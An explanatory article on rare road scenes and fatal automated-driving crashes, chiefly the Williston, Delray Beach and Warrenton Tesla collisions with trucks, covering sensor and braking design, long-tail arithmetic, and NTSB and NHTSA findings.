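# Rare Road Scenes and Automated Driving Crashes

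## Rare road scenes and how automated cars perceive and plan

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S struck the side of a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Tesla's Autopilot software was steering the car and holding its speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found no record that the software had identified the truck (*Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, 2017).

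The Williston crash is one of a class of crashes in which automated driving or driver-assistance software failed to handle a scene on the road. Others involved parked fire engines, cars stopped on a highway at night, and a pedestrian pinned under a robotaxi. Engineers often call such a scene an *edge case*, meaning a single unusual scene or combination of conditions that a system's makers may not have built or trained it for. They use *long tail* for the many kinds of road scene that are each very rare but together common enough to matter. Both terms imply that the scene was too unusual for anyone to have prepared the software for it. That may be wrong in a given case, and checking it requires some knowledge of how the software uses sensor readings to decide when to brake.

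### From sensor reading to brakes

The NTSB divides an automated control system into sensors, a data-processing suite, and the servos that act on the car. The data processing matters most in these crashes. *Perception* software turns sensor readings into a list of objects with their type, position and speed. *Planning* software predicts what those objects will do and chooses the car's path and speed.

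One example is the system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The NTSB described its design in detail after a fatal crash there. To see how Uber's rules worked, suppose that a loose horse is walking across the road ahead of a car with that system.

The car carries cameras, radar and lidar. Radar sends out radio waves and lidar sends out laser pulses, and both measure distance by timing the echo. Radar also uses the shift in the echo's frequency (the Doppler effect) to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. The echoes first produce a scatter of points. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how radar software then groups the points that seem to come from one object. Detection can already fail at this stage if the object reflects weakly or lies outside the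 sensor's field of view. A horse is large, so we can assume that the sensors register it.

The next step is classification. Uber's software had four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other". None of them fits a horse. The software might label the horse "other", or the label might switch between "other" and "vehicle" as the animal turns.

Tracking software links an object's positions from one moment to the next to work out its heading and speed. When the Uber system changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. If the label for a horse kept switching between two categories, the system would have no recorded movement to use for its prediction after each switch.

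To predict movement, the software gave most objects a goal. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. The software gave no goal to an object classified as "other". It treated the object's current position as fixed and counted it as an obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. So a horse classified as "other" and walking steadily towards the car's lane would not count as an obstacle until it was directly in the car's path.

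The Uber system braked within fixed limits. It could slow the car at up to 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), and it could increase that deceleration at no more than 5 metres per second cubed. From 45 mph, the highest speed at which Uber tested in Tempe, those limits give a stopping distance of about 42 metres. If avoiding a collision would take harder braking than that, the software counted the situation as an emergency and first suppressed braking for one second. During that second it rechecked the hazard and calculated another path, or the human operator took over. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres in that time. The software then applied the same limits again. If the permitted braking could now prevent the collision, it braked; otherwise it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. If the emergency was a horse standing still in the lane with no way round it, the system could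 only sound the alert and slow gradually, because the car was already too close to stop within the limits and got closer during the delay.

The software can therefore mishandle an unfamiliar object at any step, and the steps are built in different ways. Engineers generally build a classifier by machine learning, adjusting a neural network on a large set of labelled examples until its answers match the labels. How it handles a new scene depends on its *training distribution*, the mix and frequency of scenes in the data used to train it. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the scenes in the development data and those on the road. But people wrote the list of four labels, the rule that "other" objects have no goal, and the one-second pause. Adding ten thousand photographs of horses to the training data would not change those rules, and it would not help the classifier much until someone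 added a label for horses.

Newer designs blur this division. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the robotaxi company Waymo, contrasts the modular approach with "end-to-end" systems, which map raw sensor data directly to driving actions. End-to-end systems scale more easily and need fewer human labels for the intermediate steps, but modular systems are easier to interpret and debug, and so easier to investigate after a crash.

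### Radar and things that stand still

Radar has been in ordinary cars since the first adaptive cruise control systems of the 1990s. Its great advantage is that it measures speed directly, but this is little help in telling stationary objects apart. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph) closes on a stopped car in its lane at 30 metres per second, and on an overhead gantry sign at nearly the same speed. If the sign is 5 metres above the radar and 100 metres ahead, the two closing speeds differ by about 0.04 metres per second, too little to separate the objects in practice.

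Height would distinguish obstacles on the road from bridges and signs above it, but automotive radars have a narrow vertical opening angle and judge height badly. Scholtes and Eckstein say that radar can detect stationary objects, although people sometimes claim otherwise. To keep the car from braking for bridges and signs, they say, the software often discards these detections, especially if the object has not previously moved.

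Carmakers warn customers of this limitation in their manuals. Mopar's *Stationary Objects And Vehicles*, an owner's-manual page, says adaptive cruise control will not react to a stopped vehicle revealed when the car in front changes lanes, because the system "did not previously detect movement from it". Scholtes and Eckstein found a similar exclusion in a Volvo manual. Tesla's manual at first said its system could not detect stationary vehicles, and a later version narrowed the warning to speeds above 80 km/h and to this same lane-change situation.

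Designers tolerate this because of the consequences of the opposite mistake. A missed object is a false negative, and braking for an object that is absent or harmless is a false positive. If a commuter passes under 50 signs and bridges a day and the software misjudges one in a thousand, the car will brake hard for nothing about every 20 days, with traffic behind it. In a set of drives by the company comma.ai that Scholtes and Eckstein cite, overhead structures triggered two of ten automatic braking events in which the driver did not intervene, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road each triggered unnecessary braking too. Ten events is a tiny sample, but a survey of Tesla owners also found complaints about cars braking for overhead structures, along with complaints about cars failing to brake for stationary vehicles. This is roughly what one would expect from a braking threshold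 set somewhere in the middle.

Designers can also require more evidence before the car brakes. *Automatic emergency braking* (AEB) brakes when it judges a collision imminent, and *forward collision warning* (FCW) alerts the driver to a likely collision ahead. On the 2015 Tesla Model S, if the camera could not classify an object as a vehicle, AEB would act only if both the camera and the radar had detected the object. If each sensor independently raised a false alarm 1% of the time and missed a real object 10% of the time, requiring both to agree would cut false alarms to 0.01% but raise misses to 19%. Uber's one-second pause involved the same kind of trade-off. The company told the NTSB that it had added the pause out of concern about false alarms.

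### Who is watching the road

How much a missed object matters depends on whether a person is also supposed to be watching. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. A *Level 2 system*, such as Tesla's Autopilot at Williston, assists the driver by steering and controlling speed, but the driver must supervise at all times. A *Level 4 system*, such as the one in a robotaxi, drives without a human driver within stated conditions.

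At Level 2, a cruise control that ignores stopped cars is acceptable in principle, because the driver is supposed to brake. The NTSB was sceptical of relying on the driver, citing research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that demand passive vigilance. A Level 4 car has nobody in the driver's seat to make up for what its software misses. Uber's test cars fell between these two arrangements, with software doing all the driving along a set route and an operator behind the wheel to catch its errors.

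The stated conditions are the *operational design domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which a system is designed. Uber's domain in Tempe included urban and rural roads at up to 45 mph, by day or night, and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The software would engage only on routes that Uber had already mapped, but the operator was responsible for keeping out of heavy rain. Unlike a limit enforced by software, a limit in a manual works only if the driver has read it and chooses to obey it.

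### The arithmetic of the long tail

Limiting an automated car to a narrow domain keeps it away from some rare scenes, but not all of them. *Dash2Sim* (2026), a paper on driving simulation, points out that even within a fixed domain, each extra hour of fleet driving consists mostly of common scenes, so the rare ones cost more and more to collect. A scene may be rare because of an object (debris, an animal), a road layout (a temporary lane closure), someone's behaviour (a driver on the wrong side of the road) or the weather, and often because of several of these together.

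If there are 10,000 types of odd scene and each occurs, on average, once per 100 million miles, a car meets one of them about every 10,000 miles, which is roughly a year's driving. A fleet that has logged 10 million miles would have met any given type an average of 0.1 times. If encounters are independent, the chance that the fleet has never met that type is e^-0.1, or about 90%.

By then the fleet has encountered about 1,000 rare scenes, which cover only about 950 of the 10,000 types. The next rare scene has a 90% chance of being a type the fleet has never recorded. After ten times the mileage, 37% of the types are still unseen, and it takes 300 million miles to bring that down to 5%.

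In a set of workshop slides, Koopman (2018), a safety engineer, compared two imagined worlds in which an unsafe surprise turns up once per million miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing turns up every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing turns up only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. A blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), warns that a tail like the second world's, with so many kinds of very rare surprise, could defeat any simple process of driving, failing and fixing.

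These calculations depend on a list of scene types, which nobody has. How finely to divide the types is a choice, so a cow and a horse on the road could count as one type or two. A scene missing from the logs also doesn't necessarily lead to a crash. A car whose makers never recorded a horse may still stop for one, because a large solid object in the lane can be enough to make it brake.

At Waymo, Xu and colleagues ran an automatic filter for difficult scenes over logs of 6,391,012 miles of the company's driving. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept some 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000. This figure depends on what Waymo counts as difficult, which includes construction zones, cyclists and vehicles cutting in, so another company's filter would give a different figure.

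### Four things people call an edge case

Sometimes the phrase means a scene that is rare on the road, like the horse. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, amid reflecting red lights, is an edge case for a robotaxi. Children, raincoats and red lights are all ordinary, but a car may never have encountered them in this combination.

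A scene can also be common on the road but rare in the training data. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which presents a dataset of difficult driving scenes, judges rarity against nuScenes, an older and widely used dataset. It classes night driving as long-tail because 88% of nuScenes scenes are in daylight, and it also includes overtaking and lane changes in that category. The obvious remedy is to collect more of the missing scenes.

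More data alone will not help with scenes that the makers did not design the system to handle. Stopped cars are common, but according to the Mopar manual, the cruise control is designed to ignore them. The options are to extend the function or to keep drivers from relying on it where it does not work.

Automated cars also mishandle some common scenes that their design covers. Tech Brew (2026) gives the example of Waymo's trouble around school buses, which are so familiar that the industry does not count many of these incidents as edge cases. The software may detect the bus correctly and still choose the wrong action, which is a planning fault.

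One crash can fit several of these descriptions, and it is debatable whether the scenes in the best-known crashes were rare in any sense. Calling a crash an "edge case" explains little unless the speaker says which meaning they intend.

### The NTSB and NHTSA

Much of the public evidence about the American cases comes from two federal agencies with different jobs. The NTSB is an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable causes and makes recommendations. It cannot regulate and does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars its reports from evidence in civil suits for damages.

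The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, investigates possible defects and can require recalls. Many car features have no standard, and new technology usually reaches the road before NHTSA writes one. The agency's 2023 proposal for an automatic emergency braking (AEB) standard included a test for false braking, in which the car drives between two stationary vehicles in the adjacent lanes. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving Level 2 and automated driving systems.

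NHTSA and the NTSB can examine the same crash and publish findings that seem to conflict. NHTSA's defect investigators ask, among other things, whether a system performed as designed, while the NTSB looks for the causes of the crash, which can include the design itself.

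## The 2016 Williston crash: a Tesla and a crossing trailer

The Williston crash happened at 4:36 on a clear, dry Saturday afternoon, on a straight stretch of US Highway 27A. Joshua Brown, aged 40, was heading east in a 2015 Tesla Model S. A truck with a refrigerated semitrailer was coming the other way, and its driver turned left across the eastbound lanes towards a side road. The car hit the right side of the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, losing its roof. It then went through a culvert and two wire fences, broke a utility pole and stopped in a front yard about 900 feet from the intersection. Brown died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

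The NTSB reconstructed the last minutes from the car's stored data, which only Tesla could retrieve and interpret. Brown raised his cruising speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact. After that he did not brake, steer or adjust anything. For the last 1 minute 35 seconds, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead. Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) were both switched on, but neither activated. The data contained no sign that the software had detected the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object.

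The trailer's lower edge was about three feet above the road, just high enough for the car's hood to slide beneath it. The car lost only about 10 mph passing underneath, and its airbags did not inflate until it hit the utility pole 8.4 seconds later. The gap is also relevant to the argument about why the software missed the trailer.

### How much time there was

West of the intersection the road goes over a crest and then slopes gently down. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other from 1,132 feet. A car at 74 mph covers 108.5 feet a second, so Brown had up to 10.4 seconds to notice the truck and respond.

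Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 0.8 g, a hard stop on dry asphalt. From 74 mph, the car travels 163 feet before the brakes come on and another 229 feet before it stops, for a total of 392 feet, about a third of the distance available. At 0.5 g, the most Tesla's cruise control would apply, the total is about 530 feet, still less than half the distance available.

The 10.4 seconds is a generous figure, though, because for most of that time the truck was not in the way. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2018) reports a visibility study in which investigators drove a sedan towards a parked truck at the same intersection. They concluded that Brown had a clear view of the truck and the intersection for about 7.25 seconds. They also estimated that the truck, if it started from a standstill, took at least 6.3 seconds to get from the median to the point of impact.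 The truck driver first told investigators that he never saw the Tesla, then claimed in a second interview that he had stopped. If he did stop, Brown's car was about 680 feet away when the truck began to move, which still left room for an ordinary emergency stop.

Software that reacts only to objects in its own lane had much less time. The car struck the truck about 45 feet behind the truck's front bumper, so under the investigators' assumptions about acceleration, the front of the truck reached the Tesla's path roughly 2.5 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 270 feet away. Immediate braking at 0.8 g would have just stopped the car in that distance, and braking at 0.5 g would have cut its speed to below 40 mph. Automatic emergency braking might have started later, since on this car it acted only when it determined that a frontal collision was unavoidable.

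Anyone watching the road would have seen a long truck waiting in the median, or creeping through it, and could have anticipated the crossing and slowed down before the truck entered the lane. To do the same, the Tesla's software would have needed to recognise the truck from the side and predict its path.

### What the software was built to detect

Tesla had designed the FCW and AEB system to recognise slow, stopped and decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. The EyeQ3, a chip made by the Israeli supplier Mobileye, classified objects in the camera's images. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the closing report of its defect investigation, the chip relied on a large dataset of images showing the rears of vehicles. According to a footnote, the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target in that dataset.

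The classifier had learned to recognise vehicles from behind. From the side, a semitrailer is a long flat panel with wheels towards its ends and open space underneath, and it looks little like the back of a car or even the back of the same truck.

The radar had a separate difficulty, because a truck crossing at right angles barely moves towards or away from the approaching car. The Doppler shift of its echo is therefore close to that of a stationary object, and radar software often discards echoes from stationary objects. NHTSA notes that Tesla's radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car.

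With the cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object the camera had not classified, but only if both sensors detected it.

### Three explanations

Tesla first explained the crash publicly in a blog post, which the University of Waterloo quotes. The company wrote that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". It said the car passed under the trailer because of the trailer's height, its position across the road and the "extremely rare circumstances of the impact".

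Mobileye gave a different account. Its communications chief, Dan Galves, said that AEB was then defined as rear-end collision avoidance and designed specifically for that. In this crash, a vehicle crossed from the side, and the systems of the time were not meant to brake for that. Mobileye planned to add detection in 2018 for vehicles turning across the car's path.

Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot in-house and that the system did more than Mobileye's description implied. Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* prints both statements. Tesla said that since January 2016 the car would brake for anything that interrupted the "ground plane" ahead, if the radar signal was consistent with it. It said the trailer's high white side, together with a radar signature "very similar to an overhead sign", had prevented braking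 in this crash.

The NTSB concluded in September 2017 that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path. Like Mobileye's statement, this conclusion is about the system's design, and it implies that the car would probably have missed the truck even if the day had been overcast or the truck had been red instead of white.

Tesla's explanation comes closest of the three to a claim about rare data. The company used "rare" to describe the impact, not the failure to brake, but a white trailer against a bright sky is a particular combination of colour, light and position. If that combination was the problem, a darker trailer might have triggered the brakes, and engineers could collect more examples of pale trailers for training.

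There is little evidence for Tesla's explanation that the trailer blended into the sky. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness reported no trouble with glare. That doesn't rule out the explanation, because a sunlit white panel can blend into the sky. But the slope of the road makes it less likely that sky filled the background. At 270 feet from the intersection, the car was about 6 feet higher than the road under the trailer. A camera mounted 4.5 feet up on the windshield would have been roughly 10 feet above that road, level with the upper part of the trailer, which was about 13 feet tall. From there, most of the trailer would have appeared against the land beyond it, with more sky visible behind it as the car got closer. These estimates are rough, and no images exist that could settle the question. The pictures investigators recovered from the car came from an unrelated earlier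 event.

Tesla's point about the radar is more convincing. It fits radar's known difficulty in telling stationary obstacles from overhead structures, and NHTSA's description of the radar supports it. It also depends on an ordinary property of crossing vehicles, since any truck crossing at a right angle returns an echo with that Doppler shift, whatever its colour or the weather.

The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different parts of the system. Mobileye was describing vehicle recognition, which covered only vehicles seen from behind. Tesla was explaining why its fallback for unclassified obstacles had missed the trailer, which it might in principle have caught. The trailer's three feet of clearance may also have left much of the road surface visible beneath it. If so, the trailer would not have interrupted the "ground plane" as a parked car does. The NTSB's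 phrase "not designed to" fits vehicle recognition better than it fits the fallback, which was meant to catch objects the camera system could not classify. Even so, the fallback's dependence on radar agreement was a design choice that made it weak against this kind of obstacle.

Training data may have contributed to the crash. The set of targets did not include side views of trailers, and a classifier trained to recognise them might have labelled this one correctly. The makers left them out because they were trying to prevent rear-end collisions, even though trailers commonly turn across roads. The NTSB cites a study of 17 types of pre-crash situation involving heavy trucks, in which vehicles crossing paths at junctions without signals ranked second in cost, at $3.8 billion a year.

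### NHTSA's tests on the track

NHTSA opened its defect investigation in June 2016 to examine whether automatic emergency braking and Autopilot worked as designed in 43,781 Teslas from model years 2014 to 2016. The agency tested a 2015 Model S on a track alongside a comparable car, a 2015 Mercedes C300.

The rear-end tests used a lead vehicle that was stopped, moving slowly or braking. The testers ran them with a person driving, with adaptive cruise control alone, and with adaptive cruise control and lane centring together. Both cars avoided a collision in most of the rear-end scenarios. The testers also tried two crossing scenarios, in which a vehicle either drove straight across the car's path or turned left in front of it. Neither car responded effectively to the target, a realistic-looking artificial vehicle.

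These tests are the best available check on Tesla's white-trailer explanation, and they count against it. The Tesla and a car from another manufacturer both failed crossing-path tests that didn't reproduce the trailer or sky at Williston. The tests used an artificial target rather than a 53-foot trailer, so they could not establish exactly what went wrong on the highway. But they make it hard to argue that the system could generally handle crossing traffic and failed at Williston because of an unusual combination of light and colour.

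NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers about their products. None indicated that its AEB systems through model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. BMW told owners in a manual that its adaptive cruise control did not slow for cross traffic.

The industry had known about the gap for years. In 2011, a consortium of carmakers sponsored by NHTSA published the results of a project that had tried to develop tests for automatic braking. In its crossing-path trials, the software usually recognised the target very late or not at all. The researchers did not expect automatic braking for crossing-path crashes to reach the market soon, mainly because the events leading up to these crashes are hard to predict and a system sensitive enough to catch them might brake when it should not.

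The second problem arises at intersections like the one near Williston. Most trucks that pull into a median opening stop there and wait. A car that braked at 74 mph for each of them would endanger the traffic behind it, but a car that waited until the truck was in its lane would have two or three seconds before reaching it. Avoiding both errors requires a good prediction of what the truck will do, and more pictures of trailers would provide only part of the information needed for that prediction.

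NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 after identifying no defect in the design or performance of the systems and no incident in which they had failed to perform as designed. It added that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed. The agency judged Tesla's automatic emergency braking to be in line with the state of the art, which was not expected to handle crossing collisions. By that standard, a limitation shared by the whole industry is hard to call a defect, even if it is dangerous on roads with cross traffic.

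In the same report, NHTSA calculated that the rate of crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot. But the calculation compared miles driven before and after installation, whether or not drivers were using the system at the time. It therefore doesn't show how safe the cars were with Autopilot on, or whether they could detect a crossing truck.

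### The driver, the road and the probable cause

Brown's trip lasted 41 minutes, and Autopilot was on for 37 of them. During that time, the car detected his hands on the steering wheel for a total of 25 seconds, about 1% of the time. It displayed seven visual reminders to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six of them. He responded each time before the next, louder chime and could keep using Autopilot.

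At speeds above 45 mph, the car's software at the time allowed between one and five minutes without hands on the wheel before the first reminder. A European regulation adopted around that time called for a reminder after 15 seconds and a controlled shutdown after a minute. The NTSB also pointed out that torque on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, because a driver can rest a hand there and look at something else.

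Investigators never established what Brown was doing. They found a laptop and a mount for it in the car, but no evidence that he was using the computer, and no evidence of the portable DVD player that some news reports had mentioned. He was used to the system. According to NHTSA, Tesla's logs recorded 26,376 miles on Autopilot since October 2015, 81% of the distance the car had covered in that time. WRAL TechWire reported that a month before his death, he had credited Autopilot with preventing a collision on an interstate. Thousands of miles without a serious failure do little to prepare a driver for a kind of obstacle that the car cannot detect, especially if most of those miles were on roads without crossing traffic.

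The type of road was therefore central. Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. A system built to prevent rear-end collisions rarely encounters a vehicle crossing its path on such roads. US-27A has a median and four lanes, but it also has driveways and intersections. The car's software still classed it as a "preferred" road and would have allowed cruising at up to 90 mph.

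The limit itself was also not entirely clear. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider and clear lane markings, and US-27A fits that description. NTSB board member Christopher Hart wrote in a concurring statement that the road was "arguably a highway" and that very few owners read the manual.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It said Autopilot's operational design contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The probable cause does not mention the failure to detect the trailer. The board had concluded that the software was not designed to detect crossing trucks, and it criticized the design for letting people rely on the software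 on roads with cross traffic.

The two agencies differed mainly on whether Tesla had done enough to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA had concluded that Tesla's measures appeared to address any unreasonable risk from driver distraction and misuse. Eight months later, the NTSB found that Tesla's method of monitoring the driver was not effective in keeping him engaged. It asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to develop better monitoring and to add safeguards that would restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they had done so.

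A restriction by road type would have kept Autopilot off at that intersection, using map data the car already had, and left Brown to drive, though it would not have improved the car's ability to recognise a trailer. In September 2016, Tesla shortened some of the hands-off intervals and disabled Autosteer for drivers who received three warnings, but it still let drivers turn on Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In 2019, another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing trailer at Delray Beach, Florida.

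## Later Tesla crashes with crossing and overturned trucks

The Delray Beach crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, almost three years after Williston. Jeremy Banner, 50, was driving his 2018 Model 3 to work along US 441, a road he used every day. A truck with a 53-foot semitrailer came out of a farm driveway on his right, slowed at the stop sign without stopping, and started across his lanes to turn left. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint at 69 mph and passed underneath, losing its roof. The crash killed Banner. The car coasted another 1,680 feet, so the truck driver saw no car when he got out to look, and he phoned his company to report a hit-and-run.

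On the day of the crash, Electrek compared it with the "famous" 2016 one. Tesla knew by then that a trailer could cross in front of a car on Autopilot. It had either tried and failed to make the software handle crossing trucks, or had not designed the software to handle them.

### Ten seconds on Autopilot

Investigators had more evidence than at Williston, including about six seconds of video from the forward camera and still images from all eight of the car's cameras. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, published in January 2020, Banner switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and set it to 69 mph, 14 mph over the speed limit. He turned on Autosteer 2.4 seconds later. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel during the last 7.7 seconds before the impact. FCW and AEB did not activate,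 and neither Banner nor the software braked or steered away.

Brown had used Autopilot for most of a 41-minute trip. Banner used it for 9.9 seconds, while the car traveled about 1,000 feet. At that speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds with his hands off it, so he never received one.

A security camera at the farm recorded another car passing in front of the truck about four seconds before the crash, when Banner's car was about 400 feet away. The truck then began to cross. Banner's car would have needed 350 feet to stop, assuming the same 1.5-second reaction time and hard braking of 0.8 g used earlier for Williston. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

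The software again had less time if it reacted only to objects in its lane. The truck was moving at about 11 mph, so its front reached the car's path roughly 2.7 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 270 feet away. The estimated distance at Williston was almost the same. Immediate hard braking would have stopped the car in about 200 feet.

### Different hardware, the same limit

The Williston car relied on Mobileye's chip to classify its camera images. Tesla and Mobileye ended their partnership in 2016, and the Model 3, which went on sale the following year, had three forward-facing cameras, a radar and Tesla's own vision software. Mobileye's detector therefore cannot explain both crashes.

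Both cars' braking systems, however, were designed for front-to-rear collisions and required the camera and radar to agree. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the Model 3's FCW and AEB to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speed. At Delray Beach, Tesla said, the vision software "did not consistently detect and track the truck", and no camera detection matched the radar data at any point.

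"Not consistently" suggests that the software detected the truck some of the time. At Williston, the stored data held no sign of the truck. The newer car's vision software may have been better, or the car may have recorded more data. Either way, an intermittent detection that the radar never confirmed would not have triggered the brakes.

The Delray Beach crash also counts against the idea that the 2016 crash happened only because a white trailer blended into a bright sky. It occurred four minutes before civil twilight began, on a section of road with no artificial lighting. Darkness creates different problems for a camera, but this trailer had amber marker lights and strips of red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge. Its clearance was 3.6 feet, slightly more than at Williston, so open road was again visible beneath the trailer.

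### What Tesla changed after Williston

Several Tesla engineers later testified in the Banner family's lawsuit that the company had made no changes to Autopilot in those three years to account for cross traffic, according to Silicon UK's *Tesla Faces Engineer Claims In Autopilot Fatal Crash Case*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. One of them, Chris Payne, said in 2021 that Tesla knew of the potential for cross traffic and that "the Autopilot at the time was not designed to detect that".

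The repeated crashes show that Tesla left a known limitation in place and relied on drivers to compensate for it. They show little about whether a neural network can learn to recognise the side of a trailer because, according to this testimony, nobody had given Autopilot that task.

Tesla could also have kept Autopilot off such roads. Banner had accepted an on-screen message saying Autosteer was for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross traffic. US 441 has a divider and lane markings, but 34 roads and driveways join it within five miles of the crash site. The car's software did not enforce the cross-traffic condition, although the NTSB noted that Level 2 systems of the time could identify the type of road they were on. Tesla had never formally answered the board's 2017 recommendation to restrict the system. In another investigation, Tesla told the board that such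 limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

This position has some logic, since a driver who is supervising properly should respond to a crossing truck on any road. But it requires the driver to know that a crossing truck is one of the things the car will miss, and to be watching when one appears.

As at Williston, the NTSB's probable cause begins with the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on the automation. The board then named two contributing factors more directly than before. One was Tesla's design, including its failure to limit the system to the conditions it was built for. The other was NHTSA's failure to develop a way to check that manufacturers imposed such limits. In response to the 2017 recommendation, NHTSA had said it had no current plans to develop one.

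The courts never settled whether the limitation was a defect. In 2023 a Florida trial judge let the family seek punitive damages, writing that one could reasonably conclude Tesla was "acutely aware" of Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic (InsideEVs, *Judge Finds Reasonable Evidence That Tesla, Musk Knew Autopilot Was Defective*). An appeal court reversed him. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers, and that the company could not be held responsible for lacking a technology that nobody had yet built and that it had never claimed to sell (Kuntz, 2025, *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*). The ruling covered only punitive damages, for which Florida requires negligence as grave as criminal manslaughter. Its reasoning also applies better to Autopilot's failure to detect cross traffic than to Tesla's failure to restrict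 the roads where Autopilot could be used, which needed no new technology. The parties settled before trial (Blumberg, 2025, *Tesla Settled Suit Over Autopilot Crash With Truck Crossing Highway*).

### Warrenton, 2023

On July 19, 2023, a tractor-trailer pulled out of a truck stop on US 29 near Warrenton, Virginia, and a 2023 Tesla Model Y ran underneath it, killing the car's driver, Pablo Teodoro III. It was about 6:30 p.m. and still full daylight. The sheriff's office charged the truck driver with reckless driving, according to WTOP's *US probing Virginia fatal crash involving Tesla* (2023). Investigators obtained the car's data with a search warrant. Law & Crime's *Tesla Autopilot discovered on just before deadly high-speed crash* gives the speed as 70 mph, and Virginia authorities determined that Autopilot was on.

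The federal account of the crash is one paragraph in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which closed an investigation of 956 Tesla crashes. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it. The paragraph does not cover what the cameras registered or whether the car braked.

Tesla stopped fitting radar to new Model Ys for the North American market in 2021, so a failure to match camera and radar detections is unlikely to explain this crash. The car may have failed to recognise the trailer, predicted its path badly, or responded too late. NHTSA found crashes "across all Tesla hardware versions" in which drivers took evasive action late or not at all, but that finding doesn't show which of these failures occurred in the car.

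### Trucks lying on their sides

At about 6:35 a.m. on June 1, 2020, a delivery truck overturned on National Highway 1 in Taiwan, according to Taiwan News' *Video shows Tesla on autopilot slam into truck on Taiwan highway* (2020). A few minutes later, a Model 3 narrowly missed a pedestrian and drove into the truck. Nobody was seriously hurt.

Traffic-camera video is the best evidence for what happened outside the car. Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020) describes the video as showing the Model 3 approaching the truck in the fast lane in daylight, while another vehicle slows and goes around. The car struck the top of the truck's cargo box, according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database (2020). The Drive's *Autopilot blamed for Tesla's crash into overturned truck* (2020) mentions smoke in the footage. Smoke would fit hard braking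 but cannot show whether the driver or the software braked.

The evidence that Autopilot was on comes from the driver. Taiwan English News' *Tesla on autopilot crashes into overturned truck* reports that he told the highway police he was using it at around 110 km/h and braked as soon as he saw the truck. The police account was preliminary, and no agency appears to have published a technical report. The video shows that the car hit a large stationary object in plain view, but nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the software detected the truck without the car's logs.

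A driving system is likely to have trouble recognising an overturned truck. Seen from behind, a small delivery truck is perhaps 2 metres wide and 3 metres tall, with doors, lights, a number plate, and tyres where it meets the road. On its side with its roof towards the traffic, it looks like a blank panel perhaps 5 metres wide and 2 metres tall. The wheels are hidden behind it or stick out sideways, and the lights, if visible at all, are in the wrong places. A crossing truck still stands on its wheels and shows its side, which cameras record on every journey, but a car's cameras almost never see a truck's roof. Rotating ordinary training photographs by 90 degrees would not supply that view, because they show the backs and sides of trucks.

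In other respects, an overturned truck should be easier to handle than a crossing one. It is stationary, so the software has no path to predict, and it covers the road surface without leaving a gap underneath. This makes it a nearly ideal case for the "ground plane" fallback that Tesla described after Williston, except that the fallback needed confirmation from the radar, which has never recorded this truck moving. Software can brake for an object it cannot identify, but only if its designers let it act on evidence of a blocked road at motorway speed.

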